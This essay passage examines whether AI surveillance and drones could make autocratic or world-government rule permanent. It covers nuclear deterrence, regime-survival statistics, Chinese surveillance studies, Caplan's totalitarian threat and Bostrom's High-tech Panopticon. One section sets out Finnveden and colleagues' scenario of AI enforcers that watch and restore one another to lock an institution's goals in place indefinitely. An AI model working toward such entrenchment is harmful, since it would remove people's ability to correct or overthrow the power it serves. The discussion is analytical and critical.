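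A country with overwhelming drone forces might defeat another great power's army and still be unable to rule that country. The losing government could threaten to destroy the winner's cities with nuclear missiles, and drones built to hunt soldiers and vehicles can't stop a missile in flight. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and several keep some on submarines so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack.

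An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all the weapons, then stop almost all the rest. Russia has about 1,700 warheads ready for use. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of them, 85 would be left. Even if missile defences had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 85 would be about 43 per cent. Against a smaller power with ten warheads left, the same defences would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, so better defences would make small arsenals useless first.

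Drones can already threaten some nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and hit several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Those planes stood in the open at known airfields, whereas submarines at sea are much harder to find.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need some combination of better submarine detection, nearly perfect missile defence and a way to stop enemy leaders from ordering a launch. Its rivals would probably notice at least some of this work and could build more warheads, which would be easy if AI had greatly expanded their industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a country which expects to lose its deterrent may feel pressure to strike first. An attempt to overcome deterrence could therefore cause a nuclear war before anyone dominated the world.

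Deterrence also has gaps. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no ally that would use them on their behalf. A nuclear-armed government is also unlikely to risk its own destruction over a patent, a mine or a solar farm in space. A leader that advanced in small steps like these might become dominant without giving its rivals a reason to launch.

### What this means at each scale

Within one country, a ruler needs a lasting lead over his opponents, not a monopoly on drones. He already has some advantages they can't buy, such as control of the borders and access to phone records. A government that prevented a large armed rebellion from forming could probably keep this lead. Myanmar's army acted too late to do so, and after more than five years of war it had retaken only just over a fifth of the towns it had lost. A brief lead might be enough for a coup, because opponents who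 matched the ruler's drones a year later would be too late to defend parliament.

A state that leads in surveillance and military drones could plausibly dominate weak states that have no nuclear weapons and no rival great power to arm them. Dominating other great powers looks unlikely with present technology, because they can copy the leader's drones, cut off materials it needs and threaten nuclear retaliation. Much faster AI progress could change this, but the leader would have to stay ahead long enough to overcome all three obstacles.

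To control the whole world, an authority would need a lead over every great power at once. Current wars provide no evidence that drones and surveillance could produce such a lead. The authority would need either the kind of runaway growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe or the agreement of the other nuclear powers. Keeping the lead might then be easier than gaining it, since no foreign government would be left to supply rebels with drones.

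## Whether a regime equipped with them would last

The sixth premise is that if a ruler can watch people and select and strike targets with few helpers, and can keep his rivals from doing the same, he or his successors would keep their power and their purpose indefinitely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes AI surveillance that gives a government authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. It reserves "existential" for outcomes such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise counts humanity's loss of influence as permanent only if there is no realistic way to regain it.

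### How long autocracies have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often informal, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. By this definition, Egypt's regime survived the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. Iran's monarchy ended in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah and his advisers.

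Dictators lost power after about seven years on average, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About 13 per cent of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. In an earlier study, from 1999, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person 15, and single-party regimes 23.

If the yearly chance of failure stayed constant, it would have these consequences:

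| Yearly chance of failure | Time until half of such regimes have failed | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

A tool that halved the failure rate of the most durable kind of autocracy would add decades to a typical regime's life. That would be terrible, but it would still be far from lock-in.

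A ruler who replaced his officers and officials with machines might not even start from the monarchies' rate. His regime would be an extreme case of what Geddes and colleagues call a personalist dictatorship, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Such regimes fall about as often as their leaders do, because successors seldom keep them going. A ruler who had freed himself from a party or a group of generals would also lack the people who could arrange an orderly succession. He would have a strong motive to hold on to power, since 69 per cent of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing it, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

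### How regimes have ended

The causes in the table often overlap. For example, an economic crisis may lead to an uprising that leads the generals to remove the ruler.

| Cause | Example | What surveillance and drones change | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Zimbabwe, 2017 | The ruler can track his officers and needs fewer of them | Whoever runs the drones can lead a coup |
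| Uprising | Tunisia, 2011 | Police can find organisers early and identify marchers later | Grievances, and crowds that form without organisers |
| Defeat in war | Germany, 1945 | The army can fight with fewer soldiers | Foreign rivals with similar weapons |
| Succession | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | The heir takes over a working system of control | Ageing, death and the heir's own aims |
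| Economic failure | Indonesia, 1998 | Policing discontent becomes cheaper | Debts, shortages and unpaid supporters |
| Change of belief among rulers | Soviet Union, 1985 to 1991 | The leader can find doubters below him | The leader's own doubts |

Surveillance and military drones protect a regime most against uprisings and least against its own leader's decision to change it. If Mikhail Gorbachev had commanded a large fleet of drones, he could still have decided to reform the Soviet Union, and his subordinates could not have used the drones to stop him without staging a coup.

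A dictator's death in office seldom brings down the regime, at least at first. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But a regime that survives can still abandon its purpose. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died in 1976, but within a few years it was dismantling his collective farms and inviting foreign investors. A strong party does not remove the risk of a split either. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* points out that single-party regimes sometimes fall to palace coups or violent rebellions.

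The tools may also outlast the regime that bought them, so a country could remain under surveillance permanently even if no ruler lasts long. According to Geddes and colleagues, more than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy, whose leaders could take over any cameras and files they found. Kabul had about 850 surveillance cameras before the Taliban took the city in 2021, and the BBC reported that the Taliban were running 90,000 by 2025. Sania and colleagues add that when many agencies and companies share a surveillance system, nobody is clearly accountable for it, which helps it become entrenched.

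### The dictator's information problem

People who expect to be punished for criticism praise the government in public, so a ruler can't tell his supporters from opponents who are waiting for a chance to rebel. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because the more a ruler frightens his subjects, the less he knows about what they think. Citizens don't know what their neighbours think either. Another economist, Timur Kuran, used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

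A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how such surprises can happen. Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. The first person starts, and soon all 100 are protesting. If police arrest the second person beforehand, the first protests alone and the other 98 stay at home. If a rise in food prices then makes everyone willing to join with one fewer companion, the third person joins the first, the fourth joins them, and the crowd grows to 99.

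Surveillance that finds the second person is therefore extremely valuable to a ruler. It is much harder to find out how close the other 98 are to joining, because even they may not know.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance lets a dictator replace public benefits with arrests. If he can't identify his most committed opponents, he has to keep moderate ones content so that they don't join a protest, usually by providing welfare and public services to everyone. Once he can identify the committed opponents, jailing them is cheaper than providing those benefits.

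Xu tested this in about 2,860 Chinese counties using the Golden Shield Project, a police system that the government introduced in stages. The first phase connected population databases, identity checks in hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If someone on a police list bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 more completed it later. The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves.

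Xu compared changes in counties that had a completed surveillance system with changes over the same years in counties that did not, which controls for lasting differences between the two groups. Counties with the system spent more on police, prosecutors and courts, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. Both measures of repression have weaknesses. The police budget also pays for fighting ordinary crime, and the data on activists come from human rights groups, which recorded only about 1.5 detentions per county in 12 years. If Xu is right, surveillance saves a ruler money but leaves him with fewer contented citizens to rely on if the surveillance fails.

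### Police software and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of whether AI reduces protest. It uses 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, and 28,023 contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies. In these data, prefectures with more unrest bought more of this technology in the following quarter. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology look useless, because the police who bought the most also faced the most unrest.

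To get round this, the researchers used the weather. A program selected the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then found that weather of this kind led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition. An increase in facial recognition of one standard deviation, a measure of how much prefectures typically differ, reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. When police had bought more cameras as well as more software, the effect fell by more than half.

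Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the police's ability to identify people made the difference, and that the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police departments also hired fewer officers a year after buying the software, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

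The size of the effect is uncertain, since in two of the four versions of the main calculation it is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. All the events came from news reports, which censors can influence, although the totals were very similar to Radio Free Asia's. Unrest that depends on the weather may also be less determined than other unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

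They also describe how repression could sustain itself. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers. The purchases thus helped develop better tools for future repression.

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) argues that pervasive surveillance makes both coups and mass protests harder to organise, but the evidence it mentions concerns protests. Officers planning a coup may already meet every day at work, so software would have far less to detect than when a crowd moves towards a square.

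Surveillance's effect on ordinary obedience may wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that people in China follow rules more closely under surveillance because they restrain themselves and observe one another. They say the effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. Dictatorships that use more digital repression tend to last longer, but secure governments also have more time and money to build such systems, so this does not show that the repression keeps them in power.

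### China's protests in 2022

In 2022, China's surveillance system let officials restrict the movement of potential protesters, but it didn't prevent them from protesting. In June, officials in the city of Zhengzhou misused the health app that controlled who could travel during the Covid pandemic. They gave a red code, which meant quarantine, to 1,317 people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks, some of whom were planning to protest. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. Savers protested in Zhengzhou in July, and after guards beat some of them, the authorities began repaying the smaller deposits.

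In November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many Chinese people believed that Covid lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Within days, crowds gathered in more than a dozen cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and in Shanghai some called for President Xi Jinping to step down.

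China had more surveillance cameras than any other country, and its pandemic apps had been recording people's movements for more than two years. None of this prevented the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, which formed so quickly that there were few organisers to arrest in advance. Surveillance was far more useful to the government afterwards, when police searched phones for banned apps and contacted people whose phones had been near a protest. The crowds did not return in large numbers. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

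The protests show that such a system cannot stop every large demonstration before it begins. They are a weaker test of whether it could stop a revolution, because most of the protesters wanted an end to lockdowns, which the government could grant without giving up power. It isn't clear how much the protests influenced the decision to end lockdowns, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the restrictions were damaging the economy.

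### Whether AI would tell a ruler the truth

AI monitoring lets a ruler see what people do when they aren't speaking to officials, such as what they read, buy and write to friends. It may also disturb people less than older methods. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave university students in two Chinese regions different information about surveillance and found that digital surveillance was less likely than human agents to undermine their trust in other people. A ruler who relies on software instead of informers might therefore see more honest behaviour.

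Whether such a regime would last depends on people not thinking about the software. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka describe digital control as largely concealed from the public and made to seem normal by propaganda. In his study of the Golden Shield, Xu warns that arrests based on surveillance could make people hide their views even more, which would worsen the government's information problem in the long run, so he expects governments to make most repression less visible. But people don't fear repression they don't notice, and a ruler who wants them to fear his drones, as militants did in Pakistan, has to accept that they will also be careful about what they say. The Xinjiang platform, which flagged people for lawful habits, gave them reasons to hide almost everything.

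Officials can also distort the information a ruler receives. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could reinforce an autocrat's mistakes because it learns from data shaped by censorship and fear. A better model might correct for some of this by giving more weight to what people do than to what they say. Its output might also go directly to the ruler, bypassing local officials who hide bad news.

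AI can help a ruler a great deal in finding out who is organising against him, which is the main thing he needs to know to stay in power this year. If he wants to rule for generations, he also has to know which of his policies are making people desperate and be willing to believe it.

### Caplan's world without rivals

Economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, is the best-known argument that tyranny could become permanent. Caplan started from how the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors softened totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China because they were less committed to it.

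Caplan thought that freer and richer countries contributed to both kinds of ending. Rival states can defeat a totalitarian regime in war. They also show its subjects and leaders that people live better under another system. A regime can shut out foreign ideas, but then its economy and weapons fall behind those of its rivals. If it lets the ideas in, it risks losing the faith of its own officials.

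A totalitarian world government would escape this choice because, like Bostrom's bad singleton, it would face no outside pressure. It could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. Succession would remain a problem, but Caplan thought new technology might reduce it. Life extension could keep a leader in office, and genetic screening for personality could help the regime select loyal followers.

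He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remained. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall figure would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state.

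These numbers are guesses, and Caplan presented them as such. The figure of 25 per cent is very high by historical standards. To have that chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly failure rate of about 0.14 per cent, a fourteenth of the rate for monarchies.

However, every regime in the historical data existed in a world of many states, so the data can't show how long a regime without rivals would last. Foreign armies have overthrown some autocracies, including Idi Amin's in Uganda in 1979, but most that have fallen since 1946 fell to their own officers, voters or rebels. Caplan's argument therefore depends mainly on the indirect influence of other countries. That influence was probably strong in Eastern Europe in 1989, where many people could watch Western television. It is less obvious when a military government falls because two generals have quarrelled.

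### Lock-in with artificial general intelligence

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove the remaining causes of change. They claimed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the intellectual work humans do, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They did not claim that anyone was likely to build such an institution.

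One argument that such a regime could last is that AI could preserve its founders' goals. Human organisations change because people die and their successors understand the founding ideas differently. AI systems do not have to age, so the founders could store a detailed record of their goals together with systems that understood it. Later generations could then ask those same systems how the goals applied to a new situation.

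The next step is to protect the record from damage. Computers can keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore any copy that differs from the majority. If each of five copies has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail in the same year is about one in 100 million. More copies would reduce that chance further.

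The institution also needs enforcers that keep the same goals. AI systems could fill every post in the army, the police and the administration. If one began to behave differently, others could detect the change and restore its earlier version. No new generation or recruits would bring new ideas into this workforce, and it could prevent the human population from rebelling.

Finally, the institution would last only if no outsider could destroy it. Finnveden and his colleagues imagined that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could spread its computers across many locations so that no single natural disaster would destroy them all. Over the longest periods, an alien civilisation might be one of the few remaining threats.

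The argument is strongest on storage, because engineers already know how to preserve data by copying it and comparing the copies. It also depends on AI systems having the goals their builders intended, which nobody can yet guarantee. Copying does not protect against a mistake in the original, since every copy will contain the mistake and comparing them will show no difference.

Surveillance and drones without AI of this kind would do much less to make a regime last. Cameras can recognise a protester and drones can attack one, but a human ruler still has to decide what the system is for. He will eventually die, and his successor may want something else. Today's tools could make a regime harder to overthrow from below and might well keep it in power for decades longer, but they wouldn't stop its goals from changing or prevent power struggles among its leaders.

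North Korea shows that a regime can last for decades without advanced AI. One family has ruled the country since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed, using informers, prison camps, closed borders and, more recently, nuclear weapons. With foreign food aid and Chinese support, the regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Better surveillance might help it last longer, but its survival would still depend partly on China's decisions.

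### Drift, faction, error and surprise

Even a perfectly preserved text doesn't guarantee a fixed purpose. American judges have drawn very different conclusions from the same constitutional clauses over two centuries. Finnveden and his colleagues propose preserving the mind that interprets the text as well as the text itself. Over a thousand years, that mind would have to judge things its makers never imagined, and some of its answers might have horrified them. If nobody could overrule those answers, the authority would still be locked in, perhaps with a purpose that no human chose.

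Factions would threaten the regime mainly while people were in charge, since rival commanders would have one less reason to cooperate once there were no foreign enemies. Identical AI systems with the same goals would have much less to fight about. But before such systems could take over, the regime's founders would have to agree on those goals, and each founder would have a motive to alter them secretly.

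A regime may also destroy itself by mistake. Between 1959 and 1961, Chinese officials who were afraid to report poor harvests exaggerated them, the government took too much grain, and tens of millions of people starved. The famine shows how much harm a dictator's ignorance can do, but the Communist Party stayed in power. A world government could survive even larger errors, because it would have no rival to take advantage of its weakness. Its own weapons or an engineered disease might still end it, and no other country would exist to help the survivors recover.

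In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) expects AI to take over more and more police work in China, including planning, command and patrols, making the party less dependent on human officers. But he thinks the unpredictability of China's huge population will remain the party's greatest weakness, especially when official blunders cause hardship. The 2022 protests partly support him, since they surprised the police but did not bring down the government. A ruler with enough obedient force can survive many such surprises, though his opponents may need to succeed only once.

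Even tiny risks accumulate over very long periods, so a regime would need a yearly failure rate below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No historical record could confirm such a rate, so the claim that a regime could achieve it has to rest on reasoning about how the system would work. That is a good reason to doubt the claim, but the doubt does not compound each year as a risk of failure does. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that such a design would work as described should give a regime built on it roughly a 1 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

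## The security case for worldwide surveillance and enforcement

A system of surveillance and force that nobody could overthrow would be extremely dangerous if a tyrant controlled it. Some people have proposed building one anyway, because they feared that wars or attacks would otherwise destroy civilisation. The earliest plans relied on bombers.

### An air force for the world

After the First World War, many Europeans expected the next war to begin with bombers destroying their cities. In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), the Welsh politician David Davies proposed an international police force to prevent this. The force would have the newest weapons, such as bombers and tanks, and national armies would keep only older ones. Any country that attacked another would then face a far better-armed opponent.

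In February 1932, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, France proposed that only the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, should have heavy bombers. The French also wanted international control of airlines, since a government could quickly turn airliners into bombers. Germany, which the 1919 peace treaty had barred from having an air force, demanded equal rights before it would agree. Britain would not put its forces under the League. Its 1933 draft treaty would have banned bombing except for police purposes in "outlying regions", which would have let the Royal Air Force go on bombing villages in places like Iraq. Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference that October, and the conference broke up the next year without a treaty.

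The founders of the UN tried a weaker version. Article 45 of the UN Charter (1945) requires members to keep air force units immediately available for joint action, in numbers each country would settle with the Security Council by separate agreement. By 1947 the military chiefs of the five permanent members were deadlocked over the force. The United States wanted about 3,800 aircraft and the Soviet Union about 1,200. The Soviets also insisted that all five contribute equally, so that the Americans could not dominate it. No country has signed an agreement to supply units, and any permanent member could have vetoed the force's use against itself.

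Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a bolder plan to the UN in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material, inspect everything else, and punish violators without any veto. The United States would give up its roughly nine bombs once these controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority, and it was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Bostrom notes that most scientists on the American bomb project favoured proposals like Baruch's but had little say by then.

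All these plans required states to trust a force they could not control. Better surveillance might have eased the dispute over inspectors, but it would not have settled who had to disarm first.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Davies and Baruch wanted to restrain states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom adds the possibility that individuals will become able to cause comparable destruction.

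Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions can't be undone. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

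The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, which would now be about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

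- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when almost everyone disapproves of the act.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are selfish, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

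He distinguishes four kinds of danger, depending on who would cause the devastation and why.

| Danger | Example | Who would cause it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy (Type 1) | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | A few people with extreme motives | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Striking first becomes attractive (Type 2a) | A way to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once | A few powerful states | Global governance |
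| Small harms add up (Type 2b) | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A great many ordinary people | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| An experiment has a hidden danger (Type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people with bad luck | More study before anyone goes ahead |

The easier attacks are to carry out, the less destructive each one has to be to devastate civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably would not last more than a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release.

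### Why he turns to policing and world governance

Familiar precautions can fail against a black ball that anyone can use. Secrecy is hard to keep, because a scientist who wants colleagues to stop publishing has to tell them why, and others may make the same discovery independently. Governments can restrict uranium, but not materials as common as glass or batteries, and the threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die.

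Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. One might be enough for a pathogen, while city-destroying bombs might take hundreds. Suppose 8,200 people are willing, one in a million of the world's population, and the number required is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the number of willing people then prevents only the catastrophes that need between 4,100 and 8,200 attackers, which reduces the risk by log 2 ÷ log 8,200, or about 8 per cent.

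That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which address different dangers. A state that could monitor everyone closely enough might stop a lone bomber, but it could still start a nuclear war. Bostrom warns that stronger domestic control may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at conscription, taxation and propaganda. He lists vast swarms of killer drones among the inventions that might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, so drones could be a threat as well as a means of enforcement.

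A deadly and easily made pathogen would call for both remedies. If one country refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, a single attacker there could endanger everyone else. He writes that other states would have grounds for complaint. Forcing the country to comply would be harder if it had nuclear weapons.

He also thinks waiting for a clear warning would be risky. A working surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. States might therefore have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby.

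### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive preventive policing with a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify what the wearer is doing.

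If something looked suspicious, the AI would send the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer could ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone to investigate. Police could arrest people who ignored repeated warnings. People would be allowed to take off the tag only where other sensors could replace it, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would give little protection, since the cameras could see what people typed and read.

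The system also has safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them, and both AI and people monitor the officers. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised recording, which goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves attention. A smaller version would require tags only for people on a list of "heightened concern".

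The drone in this description investigates but does not attack. However, the officer who sends it also decides what counts as suspicious, and arming it would not require changing the surveillance. Bostrom says he deliberately chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how people could use such a system.

### What he endorses

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, but he does not say that anyone should build the Panopticon now. The reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

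He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control private life, and make people bland and cautious. A world government could have a single point of failure, he adds, because a regime that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a footnote he imagines rulers with AI police and robot workers who could kill much of their own population without fearing revolt or economic collapse, although he thinks they would also have less reason to do so.

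Readers have still taken the paper as a recommendation, partly because of its wording. Its summary for policymakers says that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance worldwide. At the TED conference, Bostrom said mass surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", according to Futurism's *Big Brother*, but might be the only way to survive a black ball. Even that claim applies only if there is a black ball against which nothing else works. In that case, people would need something like universal monitoring almost by definition, so the disagreement is mostly about whether such a technology is likely.

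### Whether mass destruction will become that easy

Nobody has devastated civilisation since 1945, but those 81 years are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk is constant, this record rules out only values above about 3.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, devastation within a century would be almost certain, so the record is compatible with both a negligible danger and a very serious one. A new invention could also change the risk suddenly.

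Attempts by terrorists suggest that biological weapons have been hard to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a lot of money, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed. It then turned to a nerve agent and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them.

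Biotechnology has since become cheaper, and AI could give amateurs some of the advice that the cult lacked. But advice does not replace laboratory practice, and a pathogen that kills some people is far from one that kills more than a billion. The premise is plausible as a warning about future technology, but past attacks do not show that it is already true.

### How many people would try

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, but he has no count to support this. Counting such people would be difficult because most people who fantasise about mass murder never attempt it. Many terrorists want something specific, such as territory or the release of prisoners, so governments may be able to bargain with them or deter their supporters.

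Someone who wants to cause devastation also needs the ability to do it. If one person in a million has the desire and one in 1,000 has the ability, and the two traits are independent, about eight people in the world have both. If each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57 per cent. Eight people are too few to destroy hundreds of cities one by one, but they could be more than enough to start a pandemic.

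Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want destruction. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule produces some of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises people and governments respond with more surveillance.

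A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. How much it would matter depends on what share of attackers the surveillance stops. If it stops 90 per cent, the number of attackers would have to grow tenfold to put the public in as much danger as before. If it stops only half, doubling their number would be enough.

Ćirković recommends deradicalisation and limiting totalitarian movements. He argues that these measures would gain time even if they did not eliminate the danger. Given Bostrom's reasoning about the number of attackers, they would probably reduce the risk only modestly, but they would be worth having for other reasons and would not require anyone to wear a camera.

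### Whether monitoring would catch them

By the same reasoning, surveillance would have to stop nearly all attackers to remove most of the risk. If there are again 8,200 willing attackers and nobody knows how many it would take to cause a catastrophe, a system that stopped 90 per cent of them would leave 820 and reduce the risk by only about 26 per cent. Stopping 99 per cent would reduce it by 51 per cent, and stopping 99.9 per cent by 77 per cent. This helps to explain why Bostrom asks for extremely high reliability.

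That would be hard to achieve because there would be many false alarms for every real plotter. An attacker might also get a job at a monitoring station and ignore alarms about his accomplices.

The most capable attacker may be a government. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet police watched citizens closely, but they were helping to hide the programme. Universal monitoring would protect against such a programme only if somebody outside the government could see the recordings and act on them.

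### Whether the cure would be worse

The safeguards in the High-tech Panopticon would have to hold under every future government. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes Steven Feldstein, a surveillance researcher, who found that even democracies with strong oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. In Baltimore, police and their contractor broke some of the announced rules during a trial that lasted only six months.

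Preventive policing is also easy to redirect. Sania and colleagues describe how surveillance data feed into predictive policing, which lets authorities act against opponents in advance. Authorities could use the same equipment to find someone planning a bombing or someone planning a labor strike, and the government would decide whom to arrest.

A world authority's interests could conflict with its task. It might keep nuclear weapons to deter rebellion, or suppress harmless inventions that could help its opponents. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a regime that went too far in preventing dangerous inventions would cause the kind of disaster he wants to avoid.

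He has two replies to the fear of tyranny. The first is that designers could build in protections from the start. The second is that if states wait for a disaster, frightened governments may rush to build something worse, so a careful project in calmer times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism. The second reply is plausible, since governments often acquire new powers after attacks. But it assumes that a careful project would take the place of the rushed one. A panicked government could instead remove the safeguards from a system already running.

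Critics also dispute who would benefit. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposes a security policy centred on humanity's survival, with means that include mutual restraint and resilience. In a response with the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but the authority running the system would probably also assess the threat.

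### Narrower protections

*Inspecting materials and laboratories.* Making nuclear weapons takes rare material and large plants, so inspectors can focus on a limited number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the one Baruch wanted, inspects facilities around the world on an annual budget well under $1 billion. Monitoring every person at $140 each would cost more than $1 trillion. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections are not the only reason, and they did not stop North Korea.

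Bostrom suggests similar measures for biology. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Suppliers could check their customers, and laboratories could vet staff and protect whistleblowers. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case already had authorised access, which shows why vetting matters. These measures would not intrude on most people's lives, but they would fail if an attacker could use ordinary ingredients or buy from a country with lax rules.

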